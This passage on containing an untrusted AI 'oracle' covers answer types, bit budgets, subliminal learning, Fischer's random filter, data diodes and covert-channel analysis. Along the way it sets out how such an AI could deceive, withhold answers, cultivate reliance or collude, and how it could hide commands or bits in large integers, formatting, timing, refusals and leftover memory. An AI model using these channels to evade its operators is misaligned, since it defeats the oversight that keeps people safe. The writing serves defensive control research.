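The restriction on the quarantined model is more useful here because it does not depend on that model's good behavior. Willison expected the model to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment". An operator can give the oracle the quarantined model's role and let it pass on only typed values. This prevents the oracle from sending free text, but it can still choose every value to mislead, and may do so only when the stakes are high enough.

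### Whether a number can carry a command

An integer can contain an injected command if it is allowed to be large enough. Jacob and colleagues argue that it cannot, because a command needs some free text. They are right about a score from 0 to 10, but their definition of the integer type sets no range. Computers already store text as numbers. In the usual code, H is 72 and I is 73, so "HI" becomes 72 × 256 + 73 = 18,505. Dividing by 256 gives 72 with a remainder of 73, which recovers the letters. A command 100 characters long becomes an integer of about 240 digits in the same way.

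A 64-bit floating-point number can hold eight characters of text. An array of 100 integer scores from 0 to 10 can hold about 346 bits, or 43 characters. Jacob and colleagues limit arrays to a small maximum length so that they can't be decoded into text this way, and integers need a maximum value for the same reason.

Where possible, the receiver should be a simple program with a fixed response to each value, because an encoded command can only have an effect if the receiver decodes it. A program that compares a number with a threshold will never do that, but a language model that sees the digits might, particularly if something else in its input prompts it to try.

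Even a tightly bounded value works as a command if the receiver acts on it. If option 3 on a maintenance menu deletes the backups, an oracle can delete them by answering 3. The operator can test for this by asking what would happen if a hostile oracle chose each permitted value. This takes a few minutes for a list of ten options. If the set is too large to check value by value, the operator has to find the worst cases, which is a good reason to keep sets small.

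The test will also find harmful lies. Jacob and colleagues treat misleading values as out of scope and acknowledge that a hijacked quarantined model could return irrelevant information, for instance by sending the bug-fixing agent to the wrong files. Types stop the oracle from giving commands outside the list, but catching a false value requires checking the answer itself.

### Who enforces the type

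Many model providers offer a feature called structured outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the provider's software blocks any token that would break the required format. According to *Structured outputs* in Anthropic's developer documentation, this guarantees valid JSON (a common text format for records), the right type in each field, and no missing required fields.

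These guarantees often don't cover bounds. The structured-output feature of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, does not support minimum or maximum values for numbers or limits on text length, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists the same gaps. In February 2026, dottxt, a company that sells a competing product, found that Google's Gemini silently ignored limits it did not support, while Anthropic's software development kit moved them into a written description and checked the reply afterwards. So an operator who asks for an integer from 0 to 10 may be guaranteed only an integer. On AWS, the operator can avoid this problem by listing the eleven permitted numbers.

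Another reason for the operator to run an independent parser is that the provider's software runs alongside the model, and the operator usually cannot inspect it. That software is a convenient way to reduce malformed replies, but the final check belongs in the release gate. *APPA* (2026), another design for securing agents, also treats the programs that validate formats as trusted and the model as untrusted.

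*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a suitable procedure in which the model only proposes a value. Trusted code puts the proposal into a standard form, validates it against trusted records and issues a new value for one stated purpose. The code can reject a correctly formed value that policy forbids, such as a real file path that is not needed for the task.

Issuing a new value also removes information hidden in the formatting. An oracle can list the five fields of a JSON record in 5! = 120 orders, which lets it send almost 7 extra bits, and it can hide more in spaces or in the choice between 7.0 and 7.00. The gate should read the values, write a new record in a fixed order and discard the original.

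Engineers who protect industrial equipment follow similar rules. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries issued *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a guide to connecting the systems that run factories and utilities. It recommends a "known good" model, in which a gate admits only traffic that matches expected structures and values. The alternative, blocking only known dangers, fails whenever an attacker finds a new one.

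The guidance also covers content inside other content, such as data encoded in base64, which represents arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A gate that checks only the length and characters of a base64 field would admit anything the sender had encoded, so it should decode the field and validate what is inside. An oracle's operator can usually do better by leaving such fields out of the type.

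A parser can also have exploitable bugs. For the most sensitive connections, the NCSC and its partners expect hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side handles it. A data diode alone does not do this. A small answer type also helps, because a parser for an integer from 0 to 10 is much easier to get right than one for arbitrary documents.

### When answers become training data

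An answer type that protects a human reader may not protect an AI model that later trains on the answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the basic experiment, the researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes replies that mention the trait or break the format. A "student" copy of the same base model trains on the remaining lists, and the researchers then ask it for its favorite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that students tended to acquire the teacher's preference, even though the filter had discarded 23–38% of the number data.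 Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards misaligned behavior.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with smaller public models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. In the most striking case, a student of the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies about preferences, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect varied greatly. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect.

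The effect grew stronger in Qwen as the researchers went from three-digit numbers to two digits and then one, although they had expected a narrower range to weaken it. One likely reason that narrowing did not help is that 10,000 lists of ten single digits can still hold about 330,000 bits. The signal would also have been hard to detect by inspection. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists.

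Scrambling the answers would not reliably remove the trait either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, based only on how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. In very small models, 40–92% of the effect remained. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They started with uniformly random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model towards a chosen animal, and changed the model's stated favorite by excluding other numbers from training. An untrusted system that could choose which values to supply might be able to do something similar deliberately, although the most effective numbers differed from model to model.

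Scores can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favorite animal then scored. The student trained only on its own writing and those scores. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of models, methods and animals, excluded two as invalid, and found a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the other 46. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few percent, and both student models were small. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

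A shared base model is therefore an important condition, at least for numbers. It may matter less for ordinary language, where *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites evidence of transfer between different kinds of model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases could carry a preference, though the effect was strong for only two of five traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two further studies in which the effect was brittle.

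This uncertainty is a reason for an operator to keep an oracle's answers and scores out of training data by default, and to decide on any exception separately. Training a model from a different family lowers the risk, and comparing the trained model with a control student could reveal some unwanted traits. The safest answers to reuse are those that the gate has verified as the only correct value. If the oracle must give the prime factors of 8,633 in ascending order, it has to write 89 and 97 whether it loves owls or is indifferent to them. The oracle can then influence the training data only by choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

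## Counting how much the answers can carry

An oracle can send information by leaving a question unanswered, so silence counts as a possible outcome. If each query has k possible outcomes, n queries have kⁿ possible sequences of outcomes and can carry at most log₂(kⁿ) = n·log₂(k) bits. A list of 32 permitted answers gives k = 33 with silence included, so a thousand queries can carry at most 1,000 × log₂(33), or about 5,044 bits. That is about 630 bytes, enough for about 100 words of plain text.

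Silence adds only 44 bits to that total because the list is long. For yes/no questions, silence raises the limit from 1,000 bits to 1,585. The release gate should report every failure in the same way, because separate messages for "no reply", "malformed reply" and "failed the check" would give the oracle three extra outcomes instead of one. It should also release answers on a fixed schedule, since their timing can carry information.

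The limit holds however capable the oracle is. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same calculation to messages that leave a language model, and notes that it requires only the number of reachable outputs, not their probabilities. The paper also relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that later processing can never add information. A gate can therefore lower the count by discarding detail. If an oracle names one of 25,600 functions in a program and the gate releases only the file, one of 400, the answer carries under 9 bits instead of almost 15. This reduction is lost if somebody later reads the full answer in a log.

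An operator can set a bit budget in advance, which limits the total number of bits the oracle may send over a stated number of queries. Every answer that anyone reads counts towards the budget, so asking ten copies of the oracle the same question and reading all ten replies uses ten queries.

How much 630 bytes can convey depends on the receiver. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that language-model compression shrinks Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. A machine that shared such a model with the oracle could therefore recover about 1,000 words from the same 630 bytes, but a person reading a list of numbered answers could not.

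### What ten bits can be worth

Rinberg and colleagues also measured how much a weak model gains from ten one-bit answers. Claude Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its own solution. The stronger Claude Opus, which had the correct solution for reference, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Among problems that Haiku had originally failed and Opus could solve, Haiku's revision was correct for 23–72% on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones. Opus's full written answers would have taken roughly 270 to 1,700 times as many bits as the ten yes/no answers.

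However, Haiku achieved much of the gain without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions in a control experiment, it still recovered 19.1% of the failed problems in a school mathematics set, compared with 23.3% when Opus answered. Across the eight benchmarks, the effect of using Opus ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 9. Recovery on short programming tasks rose from 37.9% to 51.5% when Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, but the questions then carried far more than ten bits.

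A single bit was most valuable when the question targeted the actual mistake. In one exchange, Haiku asked whether it had correctly understood the phrase "10 times more than the fourth friend". Opus's "no" identified the mistake, and Haiku already knew enough to fix it. In other cases, Haiku checked every step of a solution that had started from the wrong premise, and Opus's ten correct answers did not help.

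Rinberg and colleagues suggest having the most capable model give only yes/no answers to a weaker gateway model, which writes the reply that users see. An oracle's operator could use a trusted model as the gateway. No one would then read text written by the oracle, but the oracle could still lie in all ten answers.

### A vetted list and a single episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a vetted list of answers, L, and can earn a reward only during a limited period. If vetting each answer is impractical, the operator can estimate K, the size of the smallest dangerous message, and permit only shorter messages. Nobody knows K for a system much more intelligent than its users, so a cautious operator would set the maximum length well below any estimate.

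Suppose L lists the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. After the week, the operator ranks the companies by performance. An answer with rank r gets a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies, so the best performer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The episode then ends. The oracle must optimize only this reward and ignore later questions. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message across several permitted answers.

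Vetting each answer in L does not cover combinations of answers. If L has 32 answers, there are 1,024 ordered pairs (L × L) and about 10¹⁵ sequences of ten. At a flood-control station with two pumps, "take pump A out of service" and "take pump B out of service" may each be safe while the other pump runs, but an operator who follows both answers shuts down both pumps and floods the town.

The same problem arises if an operator uses several oracles to get around a limit on message length. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operator trusts messages of up to 5 bits but needs 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. One oracle supplies the first 5 bits and another the last 5. If nobody can judge either half until both have arrived, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both gain more from the escape than from a correct answer. The oracles may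 not need to communicate if each can work out what the other will send.

Checking each half separately solves this problem. If the answer opens a door with two locks, each with 32 settings, the operator can try the first oracle's setting on the first lock, reward the oracle if it works, shut it down and only then ask the second oracle. The first half has to be correct to pass, so it cannot also be half of some other message. This would not work with a single lock with 1,024 settings, because the operator could not test one half without the other. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for these oracles break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

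Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates when an oracle rewarded over several rounds would start to give less helpful answers to gain its user's trust. In the model, the user follows the oracle's advice some fraction of the time and otherwise acts alone. The oracle earns the user's approval in each round, and a more reliant user approves more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant.

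In Oberman's example, an oracle that gives the second kind of answer loses 0.1 units of approval immediately and, if the user starts with no reliance, gains 0.01 in every later round. The oracle values each round at 95% of the one before. If it gives this answer in the first round of a 15-round session, its later gains are worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 it loses. A sixteenth round raises the gains to 0.102. The best strategy therefore changes between 15 and 16 rounds, although the oracle and its permitted messages are the same.

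These numbers are illustrative, so 15 rounds is not a safe limit for any real system, but the example shows why limiting each message is not enough. Oberman considers a rule that caps how far one message can move events, relative to the user's current reliance, and proves that every message satisfies it automatically, even while the messages increase that reliance. Short sessions remove the incentive to cultivate trust, but they don't protect a user who already trusts the oracle when the session starts or undo the effects of advice the user has already followed.

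### Answers that a prediction already explains

The basic calculation treats all permitted answers as equally likely, but the operator can often predict most of them. If a trusted prediction gave an answer probability p, that answer carries −log₂(p) bits. That is 1 bit for p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 0 bits for p = 1.

A hostile oracle can send an improbable answer at any time, so predicting its answers is not enough to restrain it. The gate also has to add up the bits and stop releasing answers before the total exceeds a budget of r bits. Every sequence of answers it releases then has a predicted probability of at least 2⁻ʳ. The probabilities of these sequences can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2ʳ of them, and the oracle's choice among them carries at most r bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues,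 2025) proves a limit of this kind for the text that a language model produces.

Suppose an operator asks 1,000 yes/no questions and a trusted program predicts each answer with 99% confidence. An answer that agrees with the program uses 0.0145 bits of the operator's budget, and one that disagrees uses 6.64. With a budget of 100 bits, the gate can release all 1,000 answers if no more than 12 of them disagree. The oracle can choose which 12, which gives it about 91 bits of choice instead of 1,000. But the disagreements may be what the operator wanted the oracle for. If an honest oracle found 13 mistakes in the program's predictions, the budget would run out before the gate could release all 1,000 answers.

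The main current application is detecting hidden messages in the output of large computing centres. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is meant for parties to an AI agreement who do not trust each other's hardware. One party, the prover, isolates its computers so that all their traffic passes through a device belonging to the other party, the verifier. The device records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic, which prevent the prover from later altering its account of that traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of a forbidden computation.

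The prover must do this without giving away confidential data. The proposal describes three ways to do so. The prover can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. The proposal only sketches a plan for a prototype, so the best evidence that good predictions are possible comes from related work.

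Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and hides a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) in its replies to users. They report in their plain-language summary that Anthropic already limits uploads to slow such theft, but that text replies are hard to restrict because inference servers produce about a terabyte of them a day. Their system reruns a random sample of replies with the same random seed, which makes the model's choice of words almost predictable. Only about 2% of tokens remained uncertain because of small rounding differences between runs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity to hide data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a similar volume of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

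Exact reproduction would close even that gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, describes such a method in the *Summary* (2026) of its technical governance papers. Naci Cankaya showed that most of the apparent randomness comes from details of a developer's hardware and software that an auditor can record and duplicate. The auditor can then reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware. In that case, p equals 1 and the output carries no unexplained bits.

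These methods work when the attacker has tampered with the servers but the model itself is trustworthy. They would not help against a scheming oracle, because rerunning it would reproduce its harmful answers exactly, and those answers would count as fully explained. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a model that leaks its weights as part of its intended behavior. An oracle's operator therefore needs predictions from another source, such as a simpler program or a weaker model, and these predictions will usually be less accurate.

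### Fischer's random filter

Some useful answers, such as a machine design or a long program, are too large for a short list. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a filter that lets an oracle send a long answer while leaving it little choice about which one. The operator needs a program to test whether an output is good enough. Let S be the set of outputs that pass this test, and D the subset that is dangerous to use. Fischer assumes that D is much smaller than S, because an output that both passes the test and secretly serves another goal should be rare.

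The operator then draws a hash function at random from a suitable family. The function assigns each possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, with every number equally likely and the numbers for any two outputs independent. The operator tells the oracle which function was drawn, and the gate accepts only outputs that pass the test and have the number 0. Checking an output's number takes one calculation, but the oracle must search through about m acceptable outputs to find one numbered 0.

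Each dangerous output has a 1/m chance of getting the number 0. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum of their chances, which is |D|/m.

The operator also needs at least one acceptable output to survive. The average number of survivors is |S|/m. Because the hash values of any two different outputs are independent, the variance of that number (the average squared distance from its mean) is less than |S|/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity is at least d away from its mean is at most its variance divided by d². If there are no survivors, the number is |S|/m below its mean, so the probability of this is less than (|S|/m)/(|S|/m)² = m/|S|.

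Suppose there are 10¹² acceptable outputs, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| m | Chance that a dangerous output survives | Acceptable outputs left, on average | Choice left to the oracle | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | No useful limit | 1 billion | 29.9 bits | Under 1 in a billion |
| 10⁷ | At most 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 10¹¹ | At most 1 in 100 million | 10 | 3.3 bits | Under 1 in 10 |

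With m = 10⁷, the filter makes a dangerous output unlikely but still leaves the oracle a choice among about 100,000 acceptable outputs. With m = 10¹¹, it leaves about ten. Fischer points out that as m approaches |S|, only about one output survives, so the operator in effect receives a random acceptable answer. This is close to how a quantilizer works, a proposed AI that picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the top one.

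The operator has to count each distinct text as a separate output, because the hash function assigns a number to each wording separately. If a dangerous plan has 24 places where the oracle can choose freely between two equivalent wordings, it has 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, versions. With m = 10⁷, an average of one or two of those would get the number 0. An operator who counted the plan as a single output would badly overestimate the protection. The gate can avoid most of this problem by putting outputs into a standard form before hashing them.

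### Repeated queries and refusals

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per query adds up. Over 1,000 queries with separately drawn hash functions, the chance that a dangerous output survives at least once can reach 9.5%, and it can pass 50% after about 7,000 queries. With m = 10¹¹, the total risk over 1,000 queries is at most 1 in 100,000.

Asking the same question again with a new hash function also counts as a query. An oracle could stay silent until a function happened to let a dangerous output through. One commenter on Fischer's post observed that the oracle can send one bit per query by choosing whether to answer, and wondered whether it could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less".

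Fischer warns that lowering m to make the task easier when the oracle returns nothing can be very dangerous, because an acceptable answer may exist and the oracle may be withholding it. Lowering m from 10⁷ to 10³ raises the average number of dangerous survivors from 0.0001 to 1.

Another commenter suggested starting with a very large m and reducing it until the oracle produced a proof, which would leave the oracle only a couple of bits of choice. Fischer replied that this works only if the oracle answers as soon as it can. In a safer version, the operator fixes the smallest permitted m before the first query. If the operator starts at 10¹¹ and lowers m tenfold each time, stopping at 10⁷, the total risk over all five attempts is at most 1.11 in 10,000. The oracle can then gain a little by refusing, but it cannot make the operator go below the minimum.

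Fischer also suggests comparing different oracles. If one refuses a question that another can answer, it has probably been withholding answers, and the operators could discard or retrain it. But Fischer admits that this would fail if all sufficiently capable oracles worked out the same strategy and refused the same questions.

### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern argued that Fischer focused on the wrong danger. Fischer's filter is meant to exclude outputs that an oracle has deliberately made harmful, which may well be rare. Gwern thought harmful omissions were an even larger threat, and a common one, because security takes deliberate effort and a plan that leaves out any part of it is insecure.

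Gwern wrote, "An Oracle which is simply neutral is still default dangerous." In Gwern's example, an operator asks for a plan to cure cancer, generates it dozens of times and finds nothing suspicious. The plan stores its results in a MongoDB database but does not say to change the default password. Strangers find the database within hours, copy the oracle from its backups and remove its safety training. The oracle left out the password step because nobody had asked it to think about passwords, not because it was scheming.

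Fischer mostly accepted the distinction between harmful actions and harmful omissions, but replied that removing deliberate harm is still extremely useful because it leaves only ordinary security problems involving people and accidents. The cancer plan, for instance, could do no such damage if the operator kept the oracle's computer offline and carried out the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people would probably also have thought it unwise to connect language models to the internet, but had done it anyway. Fischer agreed that the filter does not solve that problem.

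Gwern also argued that a single bit could matter. Suppose an oracle can make one choice unnoticed, and uses it to pick MongoDB, which has no default password, over PostgreSQL. Both are respectable products, so nobody would question the choice, but it makes a leak almost certain. Another reader replied that this was an important bit, not a random one. If two complete plans survive the filter, the oracle can choose one or stay silent, but it cannot decide how they differ.

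Both points are right, as two examples show. If one acceptable plan in a billion is dangerous, letting the oracle choose between two random acceptable plans raises the risk to about two in a billion. If half of all acceptable plans have a security hole, a random plan is insecure 50% of the time, and an oracle that can choose between two will find an insecure one 75% of the time. The extra bit matters much more in the second case, but the risk was already serious without it.

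Other readers questioned whether D is small. One doubted that it is small for any task ambitious enough to change the world's strategic situation, since most such tasks involve technology that could also be used to take over the world. That reader still thought the method looked very useful for smaller tasks. Fischer had already limited the argument to goals that are not too ambitious. Fischer thought the filter was well suited to keeping hidden backdoors out of AI-written software, because elaborate backdoors should be rare among the valid ways to write a program.

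The filter's guarantee still depends on a number that nobody knows. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar problems with known solutions, and argues that |D| must be many orders of magnitude smaller because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise. This argument is plausible for deliberate takeover plans, but it doesn't yield a figure for |D|, and Fischer acknowledges that it is unclear how to choose m in practice. Fischer describes the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody build a powerful, untrustworthy oracle.

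### Why a bit count does not measure harm

The limit |D|/m equals (|S|/m) × (|D|/|S|). The first factor is the average number of acceptable outputs the oracle can choose from, and the second is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output is dangerous. In the example with m = 10⁷, these are 100,000 and one in a billion. Each additional bit of choice doubles the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. A bit count therefore measures how strongly an oracle can select among answers, not how harmful those answers are.

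Some dangers depend mostly on how much information an oracle can send out. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so an oracle that can only give one of 32 answers or stay silent each time would need about 1.6 trillion queries to send out a full copy of it. Limiting the oracle's total output to a few thousand bits rules that out.

For other dangers, the number of bits hardly matters. If an engineer will restart a damaged reactor when the oracle answers "yes", one bit is enough to cause an accident. The operator cannot allow less than one bit and still get an answer, so any further protection has to come from checking whether the "yes" is true or making the restart safe to abort.

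## Building a one-way path and finding unintended channels

A bit budget limits only the outputs that the operator has counted. If the oracle can also send information through a forgotten network cable, a shared disk or the timing of its answers, much more may get out than the budget allows. The operator therefore needs a path that carries only answers, and has to search for any other channel through which information could leave.

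### How a data diode works

An ordinary network link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. In an optical data diode, one end has only a transmitter, which flashes light into a glass fibre, and the other has only a sensor that turns the flashes back into electrical signals. Nothing at the receiving end can send light back, so no change to the software can reverse the flow. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules. Nexor's *What is a Data Diode and how does it work?*, a guide from a company that sells diodes, notes that software bugs and configuration mistakes can defeat those rules.

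Most network software needs a return path, so it doesn't work across a diode. A web browser, for instance, usually opens a connection by exchanging messages with the other computer. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the first message never gets a reply, so the connection never opens.

Engineers get around this with a pair of programs called proxies. The sending proxy completes the usual exchange with the sender, strips away the network protocol and passes the bare data to the diode. The receiving proxy opens a new connection to the recipient. In *Securing sensitive data transfers*, Austin (2025) recommends the pair for both security and reliability.

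The sender still cannot find out whether a message arrived, so it may send several copies. If the link loses 1% of messages at random and the sender sends three copies, all three will be lost about one time in a million. Copies don't help if the receiver is switched off. An untrusted sender could also hide a signal in the copies by varying their number or making them differ. The receiving side should therefore reject copies that differ, pass on only one, and never report how many arrived.

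The link sends no acknowledgements back, so the oracle cannot learn from it whether the release gate accepted an answer. This prevents the oracle from probing the gate by trying many answers and seeing which ones get through. The oracle might still learn the result if the operator mentions it in a later question or uses it as a reward.

A diode controls the direction of data but not its content or amount. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* advertises a diode that carries a gigabit per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model could pass through in about two and a quarter hours while the diode worked correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that a diode with no other security enforcement is not enough to secure such a connection.

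### Following one answer to its reader

Suppose an engineer asks for the most serious bug in the 400-file program considered earlier, and the oracle names function 31 of file 212. A small program on the oracle's side of the diode, the converter, first turns this answer into a simple format of sixteen binary digits. The first nine digits give the file number, and the next six give the function number minus one, so that 64 functions fit. The last digit makes the total number of ones even, which lets the receiving side detect any single flipped digit. The message is 0110101000111100. Sixteen zeros would mean "nothing found".

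After the message crosses the diode, a chip checks its structure before any software reads it. The chip's circuit is built only for this job, so a malformed message has very little to exploit. The chip accepts only 16-bit messages that have an even number of ones and either contain a file number from 1 to 400 or are all zeros. Of the 65,536 possible messages, 25,601 pass. Even if the oracle took over the converter, it could send only the values that the answer type already permits.

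The release gate then runs the checks that require more knowledge. It confirms that file 212 has at least 31 functions, applies any correctness test the operator has planned, and writes a new message for the engineer. The engineer sees "file 212, function 31" and opens the code.

Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a commercial product that divides the work similarly. Software converts files into a safer form, and a configurable chip verifies the result. Glasswall traces this "transform and verify" approach to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Converting a document takes complicated software that an attacker might subvert, so a much simpler device has to check its output.

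The NCSC revised its guidance on such systems in May 2026. Its term "cross domain" covers the movement of data between systems with different levels of trust. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) advises organisations to work out which data has to move, what could go wrong, and which controls each flow needs, rather than expect one appliance between two networks to eliminate the risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is phasing out its original import and export patterns. The replacement treats the path as a pipeline whose successive functions build confidence in the data.

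### Getting questions in

An oracle also has to receive questions, and the obvious way to deliver them is through a second diode pointing in the other direction. Oakdoor sells a gateway that combines an import diode, an export diode and two servers. New Zealand's communications security agency, the GCSB, sees a benefit in separate paths because they make it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get information out.

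Ordinary software can undo that benefit. Suppose the server on each side forwards whatever network traffic it receives. Each diode still passes data in only one direction, but a request can travel through one and the acknowledgement can return through the other, so the two computers can open the normal two-way connection that the diodes were meant to prevent. An intruder can then try an attack, watch the response and adjust, as they could over a network cable. Engineers call this kind of design an anti-pattern because it looks like a solution but leaves the problem in place.

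A sound two-way design separates questions and answers into two flows, each with its own format, converter and verifier. Neither flow carries acknowledgements for the other. The trusted side never sends a question automatically in response to an answer, since that would let the oracle exchange messages with the program that writes the questions. Instead, a person can release each question, or a program can release a list the operator fixed in advance.

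The question verifier matters even though the people asking the questions are trustworthy, because text they copy from a website or an email could contain a message to the oracle from someone else, perhaps another AI system. A fixed query format leaves less room for such messages.

Most cross-domain systems protect a sensitive network from a less trusted one outside it. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that threats can also come from the more trusted side. With an oracle, the main threat is inside the box, so an operator who buys standard equipment should check which side it was designed to protect.

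The operator can also limit when the path is open. In their guide to industrial connections, the NCSC and its partners recommend enabling a connection only when somebody needs it. An operator could power the outgoing transmitter only for one second at the end of each query.

### Signals outside the answer

A diode passes on the timing of a message along with its content. Suppose an oracle chooses from 32 answers, which carry 5 bits, and can send its answer in any second of a given minute. The choice of second carries log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits, more than the answer itself. There are 32 × 60 = 1,920 combinations of answer and second, or 1,921 outcomes with silence included. Over a thousand queries, the oracle can send about 10,900 bits this way, compared with 5,044 using only the choice of answer or silence.

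The capacity of this channel depends on how precisely somebody can observe the time. If a log records milliseconds, the same minute contains 60,000 possible moments, which can carry almost 16 bits. The defence is to hold every answer until the end of the minute and to keep the original arrival time out of any record that people or other programs read. This makes the operator wait a little longer but removes all 5.9 bits. If the oracle misses the deadline, the gate reports an ordinary failure, which the bit budget already includes.

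Other properties of an answer can carry signals in much the same way:

| Channel | How an oracle could use it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Vary the size of an answer, which an eavesdropper can see even if the content is encrypted | Pad every answer to one fixed length |
| Refusals and errors | Fail in different ways | Report every failure alike |
| Resource use | Fill a disk or slow down a processor that another program also uses | Give the oracle separate hardware |
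| Memory | Leave a note that a later query can read | Restore a clean copy after every query |

Error messages have long been a source of leaks. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives an example from the Unix operating system, which returns an error when a program tries to delete a folder that isn't empty. A program with access to secret files can send one bit by putting a file in the folder or taking it out. A second program, without that access, then tries to delete the folder. It learns the bit from whether the deletion succeeds, without ever reading the file.

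Changing Unix to close this channel could break programs that rely on the refusal, but the designer of a new interface for an oracle can leave out operations whose success or failure depends on the oracle's files.

Limits on a single episode rely on the oracle being unable to carry plans from one question to the next, which it could do through memory without any information leaving the box. If it can save a file, it can divide a plan across a hundred queries and track its progress. A reset therefore has to clear temporary files, caches and GPU memory as well as the conversation. The safest method is to switch the machine off and reload everything from a copy that the oracle cannot alter. Even then, the oracle can regain information from earlier episodes if an operator pastes its previous answers into a new question.

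### How to search for covert channels

The 1993 guide describes several ways to find channels that nobody meant to build. One of them, the shared resource matrix, starts with a list of everything that one program can change and another can detect. The analyst records which operations modify each item and which read it, then looks for indirect routes. If a full disk causes the gate to report an error, for example, the reader can learn something about the disk without ever looking at it. Finally, the analyst labels each possible channel. For a simple oracle, part of the result might look like this:

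| Shared item | What changes it | What can detect the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer record | The oracle | The gate and the reader | Legal |
| Time of submission | The oracle | The gate, and the reader if the gate releases answers at once | Potential channel |
| Free disk space | The oracle, by saving files | The gate, when it cannot write its log | Potential channel |
| Temporary files | The oracle | The oracle, during its next query | Same sender and receiver |

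The guide includes the last label because an ordinary program gains nothing by sending a secret to itself. An oracle's operator should treat that row as a potential channel, because sending information to itself lets the oracle work across episodes.

The method is only as good as the description of the system. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix based on a Unix system's reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. For one internal variable, analysts using the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations. Automated tools at the time tended to raise false alarms instead. In one program of about twenty lines, a tool reported 117 illegal flows of information, and all but one were false alarms. A more careful method avoided many false alarms but took two programmer-years to apply to a single operating system.

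A second approach is to try to prove that no channel exists. Let X and Y be two users of a system, and let *w* be a sequence of inputs from all its users that ends with a request from Y. Let Y(*w*) be the output Y then receives, and let *w*/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X) for every such sequence. This means Y would see the same outputs if X had never done anything.

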